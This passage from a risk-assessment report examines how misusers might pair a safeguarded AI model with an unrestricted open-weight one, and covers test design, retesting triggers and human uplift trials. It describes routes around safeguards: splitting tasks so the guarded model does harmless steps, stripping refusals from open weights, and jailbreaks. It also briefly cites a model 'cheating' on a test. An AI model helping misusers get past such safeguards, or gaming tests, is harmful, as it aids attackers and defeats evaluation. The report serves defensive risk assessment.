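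The researchers note that their model can represent several AI systems by using a range of benchmark scores. A range can describe a population in which some attackers have a strong model and others a weak one. It can't show what one attacker gains by using both, so a tester would have to run the two models together on the benchmark and enter that score. The method also assumes that an AI that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. A pair that includes a model with safeguards may break that assumption more often, because refusals depend on how harmful a task looks as well as its difficulty.

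Safeguards are the hardest part to adapt. The SaferAI models assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. As safeguards improve, the researchers suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and they write that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given model. But a model with robust safeguards can still add to the harm when attackers combine it with another model. In the two-step example, the guarded model refuses every harmful request, so a single access probability for the whole model would be zero, and the assessor would predict that attackers succeed 8% of the time, using the unrestricted model alone. But they succeed 64% of the time, because the guarded model still helps with the harmless step. An assessor should therefore set a separate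 access probability for each step.

Anterola and colleagues use a related shortcut. They estimate the harm from a publicly sold model and multiply it by a number that depends on the kind of release, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights. For a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added cyber harm under $1 billion a year. They describe their inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. The multiplier suits identity checks better than refusals, because identity checks can keep an attacker from getting harmless answers as well as harmful ones, while refusals leave the harmless answers available.

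Estimating every combination of capability levels would take experts a lot of work. The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Adding five levels for a partner model would raise that to 250. The assessor could instead measure the pair's benchmark score directly and treat the pair as a single AI at that level, which would keep the number at 50. The assessor could then report both the total increase and the increase from this release in terms of expected harm instead of success rates.

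## Choosing which models to combine and when to test again

Ten guarded models and eight unrestricted ones form 80 mixed pairs, with one model of each kind. Including same-kind pairs, the 18 models form 153 pairs, and they also form 816 sets of three. Testing the mixed pairs alone takes 126 passes through the task set. Each pair needs a combined run, each of the 18 models needs one run directly and one in steps, and each guarded model also needs a helpful-only run. At 300 tasks a pass, the tester has 37,800 attempts to grade.

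Testing every pair can also produce false alarms. Suppose no pair gains anything, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3 points. The largest of the 80 measured gains would still be about 7 points by chance. A tester should therefore rerun the pairs with the largest gains on new tasks.

### Cutting the list

A developer about to release one guarded model can start by testing the 8 mixed pairs that include it. The developer also needs the best score among existing combinations, because a new pair that reaches 40% adds no measured risk if an older guarded model already reaches 40% with the same partner.

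The remaining cuts depend on the domain, since the same model can be guarded in one field and unrestricted in another. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss always refused long-form questions about biological threats but never refused a task in the company's cyber tests, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. A tester would list it as guarded for biology and unrestricted for hacking.

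Within a domain, the tester can also drop any guarded model that answers most of the harmful requests and any unrestricted model that completes the tasks alone. An unrestricted model may already be able to complete some hacking tasks alone. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

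A misuser's access to models depends on their skills and resources. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of a model developer. According to the framework, running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. However, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then use. The tester should therefore check whether such a copy already exists, as well as whether the misuser could make one.

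Cost matters most for tasks that need many attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that one long run on a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases these figures on the developers' advertised prices. The cheapest model was also clearly the weakest of the four on that test, so a tester who drops the expensive models could lose the most capable ones.

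Suppose three of the ten guarded models answer most of the hacking requests, and two of the eight unrestricted models are altered copies of the same base model. Removing those three models and one of the two copies leaves 7 × 7 = 49 pairs. If the misuser has only one consumer graphics card, and three of the remaining unrestricted models can't run on it and aren't available on any hosting service, 28 pairs are left. The tester could try each of those pairs on 50 tasks, then run the best eight pairs on 300 new tasks. That takes 3,800 combined attempts, compared with 24,000 for testing all 80 pairs on 300 tasks.

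The short first round may discard a pair that works well. To check, the tester can run the full test on a few of the 20 dropped pairs, chosen at random. This reliably detects a problem only if the first round dropped many good pairs. If five random pairs show no gain, the tester can be 95% confident only that no more than eight of the 20 would show one.

### The strongest of each kind

Testing only the most capable guarded model with the most capable unrestricted one can miss the best combination. It would have done so in the 2024 pair tests, where Mistral 7B did better with Claude 3 Opus than the larger Mixtral did. One likely reason is that a solo score covers the whole task, including the difficult part that the guarded model would do. The partner only has to do what the guarded model refuses, and a model can be good at that and still fail the whole task alone.

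General rankings can mislead too. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, does well on general benchmarks. But when AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on hacking, it fell well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. Another simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

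| | Leading US models, safeguards off | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, while Anthropic's filters kept most answers about advanced hacking out of that material. This is a guess, but it would explain why Kimi K3 is strong overall and weaker at hacking.

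The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards, so those scores serve as a helpful-only run. They leave plenty of room for a guarded model to help Kimi K3 on these tasks. Whether a guarded model would help depends on how much of the difficult work looks harmless enough for it to do. Neither institute has published scores for a pair of models.

A shortlist that allows for these problems would include the unrestricted model with the highest score in the domain and at least one smaller or cheaper model from another developer. To choose guarded models, the tester can compare helpful-only scores in the same domain. Outsiders usually can't get helpful-only versions, so they would have to rely on developers' published scores or on tests like the one by AISI and CAISI.

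### How far open-weight models trail

Published comparisons usually give the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first performed as well as the open-weight model does now. Epoch AI calculated the general averages in the table and the October 2026 cyber figure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared scores on an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. AISI measured both July figures.

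| Published | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Average of the leaders | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

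AISI's short tasks were 70 problems at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026 at every level. AISI treats the longer network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also notes that a model may stall on them because it can't keep a long plan going, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI's earlier internal tests, on models released from January to September 2025, found a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI expects it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

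The October figure may not mean that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests and assessed different models. Even for GLM-5.3 alone, results vary widely. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026. That difference is well within chance and suggests a lag of about four months. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, ran this test.

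Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, and Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

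Such scores can partly reflect code that a model remembers from training. In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software, and remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model chosen for a combination because of its score on such a test might do worse on unfamiliar software.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because private testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which can make the models perform worse.

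A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in ability. When GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI equates its average lag of four months with 8 points on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The difference in ability is more useful than the lag for choosing pairs, because it shows how much the guarded model might add.

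### Whether the unrestricted model really answers

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests. SaferAI rated its ability as only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7 because that model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 would be natural candidates for a pair test because they differ so sharply in how often they refuse cyber tasks.

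GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but CAISI's results suggest that it blocks some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the US models CAISI compared it with. A tester who pairs GLM-5.2 with a guarded model on biology should therefore count GLM-5.2's refusals first, because Llama 2's refusals lowered some pairs' scores in 2024. CAISI adds that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards, so a tester estimating the worst case would need a copy without them.

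### Pairs that offenders have used

Some offenders already use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company was increasingly stopping people who appeared to do so. In one case, an influence operation that probably originated in Russia used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models apparently made by other companies. In another, Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing. They wanted to run the phishing automation on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Axios also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each caught the same offender, which suggests that the offender used both companies' models.

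OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. OpenAI adds that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work.

None of these cases includes a measurement of how much the second model helped. Someone might use a separate video model just because it makes better videos. The phishing case is closest to the combinations that Jones and colleagues tested, but OpenAI could see only what the accounts did in ChatGPT and had to infer the rest from their requests. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told Axios that most offenders were improving tactics they already had.

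Companies are also likely to miss cases. A company notices a second model only if the offender mentions it, leaves traces of it in a request or turns up in another company's records. The reported cases are therefore a minimum and can't show how common the practice is, but they can still help a tester choose pairs. For example, ChatGPT with DeepSeek for phishing and a text model with a video model for propaganda are worth testing even if other pairs have higher benchmark scores.

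### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* is one of the more thorough published assessments of an open-weight model before release. OpenAI's researchers studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of someone with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They retrained it to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity, to see whether it would exceed what existing models could do.

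In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss scored above o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for high risk in both fields.

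The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not advance the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, the researchers describe the net new harm from the release as limited.

The researchers acknowledge a bias in their comparison with other open-weight models. They retrained only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what a determined person could get from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was, which strengthens the conclusion.

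The study did not test any combination of models, though the researchers list combining gpt-oss with other language models among the methods that might have raised its scores. They used the helpful-only o3 as an upper estimate of what someone could achieve by tricking a guarded model or by breaking harmful requests into harmless ones, citing Jones and colleagues for the latter. This is a reasonable rough ceiling for what o3 could contribute, but it doesn't measure how much gpt-oss would add for someone who already had access to o3 with its safeguards, which is the relevant question for an open-weight release.

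The researchers' results suggest that releasing gpt-oss probably added little risk in combination with o3. The publicly sold o3 refused only 0.7% of the cyber tasks, so someone misusing it had little need for a second model on those. In biology, another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most tests and could have been used with o3 instead. But the researchers didn't measure how readily other open-weight models would do the parts that o3 refused, and the biology conclusion depends on that.

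The baseline also began to go out of date before the study ended. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had completed its analysis, so its tests don't include them. By April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was about 11 points ahead of gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index, a larger gap than the average between open-weight and closed models.

### What should trigger a new test

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* asks developers to test again after a material change in a model's training data, post-training methods, design, tool use or release method. These changes all concern the developer's own model, but a pair's score can also change because of something another company does.

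The most common reason to test again is the release of a new model. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and by the end of August both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had overtaken it on hacking tests. A developer that tested a guarded model with the strongest open-weight partner in June would have needed to test it twice more within three months. To limit the work, the developer can test only the pairs that include the new model. With the 18 models above, a new unrestricted model would need two solo runs and ten combined ones. The developer should also repeat one unchanged pair. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, the grader or one of the closed models has probably changed.

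Developers sometimes get notice before a new model's weights are published. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short, since CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after that model's release. But a developer that keeps its tasks, graders and scores for individual models ready could test a few pairs of models in that time.

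A drop in price should also trigger a new test, or at least a new calculation. Suppose a pair succeeds in 2% of attempts, each attempt costs $85, and a misuser has $850. Ten independent attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success. If the price falls by 90%, the same money buys 100 attempts and the chance rises to 87%. Cheaper attempts matter less when failures alert the victim. OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges. They considered that many tries feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but likely to deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. Falling hardware requirements can have the same effect as falling prices. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' performance within a year or less.

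A guarded model can suddenly become unrestricted if someone removes its safeguards. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of the model's normal abilities. It is safest to assume this will happen to any open-weight model, so the tester should treat it as unrestricted from the day its weights are public. It is still worth recording when a good altered copy appears, because people without the skill to make one can then use it. A closed model can also lose its safeguards if someone finds a new jailbreak or its developer relaxes its filters, but the developer can restore them.

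### How an old approval expires

In this hypothetical example, a developer allows a gain of at most 10 points from any release. Its guarded model scores close to zero on its own and stays the same throughout the year, but the best available unrestricted model changes.

| Month | Best unrestricted model alone | With the guarded model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5% | 12% | 7 |
| May | 12% | 40% | 28 |
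| September | 45% | 48% | 3 |

The developer correctly approves the model in January. By May, a new unrestricted model can do the parts of the task that the guarded model refuses, but it still can't do the hard part, so the guarded model's contribution rises to nearly three times the limit. By September, a stronger unrestricted model can do almost everything alone, so the guarded model's contribution falls back below the limit, even though misusers now succeed about half the time.

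A developer that tested only in January and September would pass both times but miss the months in between, when restricting its model would have made the most difference. By September, a restriction would lower the success rate by only 3 points. An approval therefore needs an end date as well as a list of triggers for retesting. For hacking, a limit of about three months seems reasonable, because the strongest open-weight model changed twice in under three months in 2026. The published list of baseline models should also include their prices, so that others can tell whether the approval still applies.

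## Running studies with people who can use several models

A pair test follows a fixed script. A person with the same two models has to decide which one to ask, ask it well, notice wrong answers and carry out the instructions. They will do worse than the script if they never think of using the second model, and better if they find a better way to divide the work. A pair's score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what people could do with the two models. Some kinds of harm also require manual skill, which no test of written answers measures.

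### How a randomized uplift study works

The researchers recruit people who resemble the likely misusers, such as novices with no laboratory training. They randomly assign these people to groups with different tools and give everyone the same tasks and the same amount of time. Random assignment evens out differences in talent and motivation on average, so the gap between the groups' success rates measures the effect of the tools. If people chose their own tools, more motivated participants might pick AI more often, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of motivation.

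Graders shouldn't know which group produced the work. Researchers should register their definition of success and planned analysis before they see any results. They should also count all participants in their assigned groups, including those who quit, because people who give up on a hard task may differ from those who stay.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts 33 guidelines from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering to trials of this kind. It lists problems such as control participants secretly using a model, participants passing answers to people in another group, and companies updating models halfway through a trial. It advises researchers to fix the model versions in advance and to monitor whether participants follow the rules.

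### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Three of the five tasks form the core sequence of steps, and the main measure of success was completing all three.

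Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The table shows how much better or worse the group with AI did on each task.

| Task | Difference | Ratio | 95% range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 points | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
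| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 points | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| Core sequence | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Every range includes 1, the value for no effect. The range for the core sequence is so wide that AI could have cut success to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

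Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed than did. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have required about 75 people per group. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Because so few people finished, the researchers added an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, and that it makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best evidence for some benefit comes from partial progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, and that group grew cells successfully about six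 days sooner.

Participants in the AI group could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, or use several at once. The researchers turned off the safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Turning off classifiers doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training, so these models fall between guarded and helpful-only. Firewalls blocked other companies' models, so nobody had an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

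The researchers took unusual care to keep the control group away from AI. The study supplied participants' laptops and phones, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all known AI tools, including AI-written answers in search engines. Participants could read online forums but not post in them, and the study blocked email and messaging. The two groups worked in separate rooms. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted occasional AI use, and excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

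### Novices answering written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI models scored better than people with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. Overall, the researchers estimate that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87.

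That figure appears to be an odds ratio, because the researchers describe its range as an odds-ratio interval. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly 3.5 times as high, so the effect is large by either measure.

| Task set | Internet only | With AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
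| One coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | not given |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the first two sets in the table. On the long design problem, where AI didn't help, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add.

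Models alone often beat the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Novices probably asked poor questions or ignored good answers on tasks that a model could have completed alone.

The study is smaller than its range of tasks suggests. Ten people from outside science and engineering provided all the answers in six of the eight sets, with at most two people attempting each question. The researchers alternated these ten between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern instead of at random. The other 47 participants, who could program, each typically did one coding task, with or without AI.

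The participants could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 once Anthropic released it, and a range of other models through one platform. The models named in the text are all commercial products with safeguards. The safeguards apparently did little, since Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The percentage comes from participants' notes, which may not mention every refusal. It also matches 69 out of 77, and the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

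The study relied more on trust than the laboratory trial did to keep the control group from using AI. Participants had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI-written answers, and the platform recorded every use of its models. Zhang and colleagues concede that they can't rule out AI use elsewhere, but most people on the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers.

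### Why the results differ

Participants in a written test can submit a model's answer directly, but participants in a laboratory have to carry it out with clean technique and recognize healthy cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show people what to do with their hands.

The models were also worse at some of the laboratory tasks. For the DNA task, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group, but they asked for the right materials about as often.

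Success rates without AI differed too. In the laboratory, 55.3% of participants without AI succeeded at growing cells, so no tool could have raised that rate more than about 1.8 times. On the written tasks, novices without AI got about 5% right, which left room for a fourfold rise.

The two results may not conflict. If accuracy without AI is 5%, the lower end of the range in Zhang and colleagues' study corresponds to about 2.4 times that accuracy, which is within the range of 0.74 to 2.62 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. Both trials are small enough that the true effects could be closer together than the estimates of 1.4 and 4.

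Neither trial measures what combining models adds. Participants with AI in both trials had the whole set of models, so the effect would look the same if one model had given all the help. More importantly, neither team describes giving people a model with safeguards and an unrestricted one to combine. In the laboratory trial the filters were off, and in the written study few people seemed to need a way around refusals. Participants used a second model mainly to check the first, and about half of those with AI voiced uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues' work on combinations as a reason for offering several models, but no group in their study isolates the effect of combining them.

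### Four groups instead of two

A study of two models in combination needs a group for each set of tools. All four groups have internet access. One has nothing else, one also has an unrestricted model, one also has a model with its normal safeguards, and one has both models. The results below are hypothetical except for the internet-only rate, which Hong and colleagues observed.

| Group | Success rate |
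|---|---|
| Internet only | 6.6% |
| Internet and the unrestricted model | 8% |
| Internet and the guarded model | 9% |
| Internet and both models | 20% |

Each question about the models uses a different subtraction and needs a different number of people. The last column gives the size each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Question | Calculation | Result | People per group |
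|---|---|---|---|
| How much do the two models add to the internet? | 20 − 6.6 | 13.4 points | about 100 |
| How much does the guarded model add for someone who has the unrestricted one? | 20 − 8 | 12 points | about 130 |
| How much better are both than the better one? | 20 − 9 | 11 points | about 160 |
| Do the two together add more than their separate effects? | 20 − 8 − 9 + 6.6 | 9.6 points | about 320 |

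A developer deciding whether to release a guarded model needs the result in the second row. If money is short, it can drop the group that has only the guarded model, because the first two rows don't use that group. The remaining groups match the three conditions recommended earlier for reporting a total increase and an increase from one release. Without the dropped group, the developer won't learn whether the guarded model helps people on its own, but a pair test can give some idea.

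A study of people who can use several models should use a two-sided test, because a second model can also make people do worse, for example by contradicting a correct answer. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI helps.

### How many people it takes

The number of people per group depends mostly on how rare success is and how small a change the researchers want to detect:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

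Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 317 people per group. Hong and colleagues had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other. Even the difference they found in success rates for growing cells, 55.3% versus 68.8%, would take about 200 people per group to detect with the same power.

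Detecting an interaction of the same size, 6.6 points, takes about four times as many people in total. Its estimate combines the chance errors of four groups instead of two, so its variance is twice as large for the same group size. Each group must then be twice as big, and there are twice as many groups, which raises the total from about 630 to about 2,500. If three of the groups stay at 6.6% and only the group with both models reaches 13.2%, about 2,160 people are enough, because rates near zero vary less.

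No one is likely to run a laboratory trial with 2,500 people. Each participant in Hong and colleagues' trial could attend 156 hours of sessions. At $28 an hour, the rate Zhang and colleagues paid participants who didn't write code, wages for 2,500 people attending that many hours would come to about $11 million before any laboratory costs.

Researchers can save money by measuring how many intermediate steps participants complete instead of whether they finish. This gives a result for nearly everyone, and the laboratory trial found a benefit in the intermediate steps but not in the completion rate. The measure can mislead, though, because reaching step 4 of 7 doesn't matter if nobody gets past step 6.

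On written tasks, each person can also answer some questions with each set of tools, so that differences in ability between people largely cancel out. With 100 people each answering five questions under each of the four conditions, the researchers would collect 500 answers per condition. Five answers from one person carry less information than five answers from different people, but far more than a single answer. This design doesn't work well for laboratory skills, because someone who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't unlearn it before the next condition.

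The cheaper plan is therefore to run the four-group study on written tasks and use the laboratory for only two or three groups. It also makes sense to start a study with people only if a pair test has shown a gain, since the scripted test costs much less to run.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after trial runs with volunteers, that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, which should instead aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. This approach has some merit for studying combinations. Records of which model each person asked, and for what, would show whether novices think of using a second model at all, and a few dozen people might be enough to find out. But a description can't show a developer whether the guarded model adds 2 points or 12, and an assessor needs that number to compare the result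 with a threshold.

### A control group without AI

Unblocked AI-written search answers hide part of a model's effect because they also help the internet-only group. In the doubling example, if a fifth of that group gets the full benefit of AI from these answers, the group's success rate rises from 6.6% to 7.9%. Detecting the smaller measured effect then takes about 530 people per group instead of 317.

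AI-written search answers are a worse problem in a study of combinations, because they come from a guarded model. A participant given an unrestricted model and ordinary search already has one model of each kind, so comparing that group with the group given both models will understate what the guarded model adds. Researchers should block AI search answers in all four groups, not only in the control group.

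Blocking AI-generated answers makes a study less realistic, because people outside the study can use them. Blocking also doesn't remove AI-written text from ordinary web pages, and limiting participants to older pages makes the task less realistic too.

Firewalls, supplied devices and supervised sessions limit participants to their assigned models better than instructions do, but participants can still use other models at home. Hong and colleagues forbade participants to study the tasks outside sessions but couldn't check whether they complied. In a four-group study, this is a problem for the model groups as well as the control group, because anyone can download an unrestricted model or open an account for a guarded one. An anonymous exit survey of every group would at least give a rough count of participants who used models they weren't assigned.

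### Harmless tasks that a model still refuses

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which require similar skills but do no harm. The five tasks in the laboratory trial used unrelated, harmless materials, so nobody carried one dangerous project from start to finish. An ethics board approved the protocol, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorized it. Two funders each had one representative on the advisory board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the makers of the models in the trial. The researchers state that the funders had no authority over the design.

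A harmless proxy task doesn't trigger the guarded model's refusals, so a study that uses one will find no interaction between the models even if there would be a large one on the real task.

Researchers can study how people combine models without teaching them anything dangerous by using artificial refusals on a harmless topic. In a study of bread baking, for example, they could set the guarded model to refuse every question about yeast, while a weaker model answers questions about anything. The study would then measure whether people notice the gap and use the second model to fill it. It wouldn't show how often a real guarded model refuses, but a pair test can measure that without volunteers. Participants may also try less hard to get around an arbitrary rule about yeast than a determined misuser would to get around a real refusal, so the result would probably be an underestimate.

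If the researchers use realistic tasks instead, half the participants in a four-group study will have an unrestricted model. The researchers should keep that model on study devices, record its use, and publish totals but not the conversations. Consent forms should tell people that the model may produce disturbing or false material.

### A proposal for standard studies

Published studies are hard to compare. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) lists nine earlier evaluations that tested people on harmful tasks. Four don't report how many people took part, and two of the rest had groups of 8 and 10. The paper's table also shows that a single figure can be unreliable. In studies where people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic reported that AI help multiplied scores by 2.1 in its document on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 1.5 for the same model three months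 later.

The researchers, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a common design with three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The main measure is the uplift ratio

U = score of people with AI ÷ score of people alone

and a second ratio divides the score of people with AI by the better of the two solo scores. On LAB-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' novices would get a second ratio of 42.2 ÷ 60.5, or 0.70, so they lost much of what the models could do. On Humanity's Last Exam it would be 27.8 ÷ 21.1, or 1.3.

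To cover combinations, the design has to define "AI" as a named set of models and run all three conditions, or at least the two with AI, for each set. The scores for models alone can come from a pair test. The proposal doesn't otherwise address people who use several models together.

If nobody in the control group succeeds but someone in the AI group does, the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has made something newly possible, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite ratio may be due to chance. If each group has 10 people and the true success rate is 6.6% in both, there is about a 50% chance that no one in the control group succeeds and about the same chance that someone in the AI group does. A model that gives no help would then produce an infinite ratio about one time in four. Studies should therefore also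 report the difference in success rates in percentage points.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They recommend that studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and they suggest being lenient when a study tests several hypotheses at once. In the doubling example, 95% power raises the number from 317 to about 526 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false findings and sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. At 80% power, that requires about 538 people per group. The two recommendations require nearly the same number of people but protect against opposite errors, and for a release decision the first seems the better choice.

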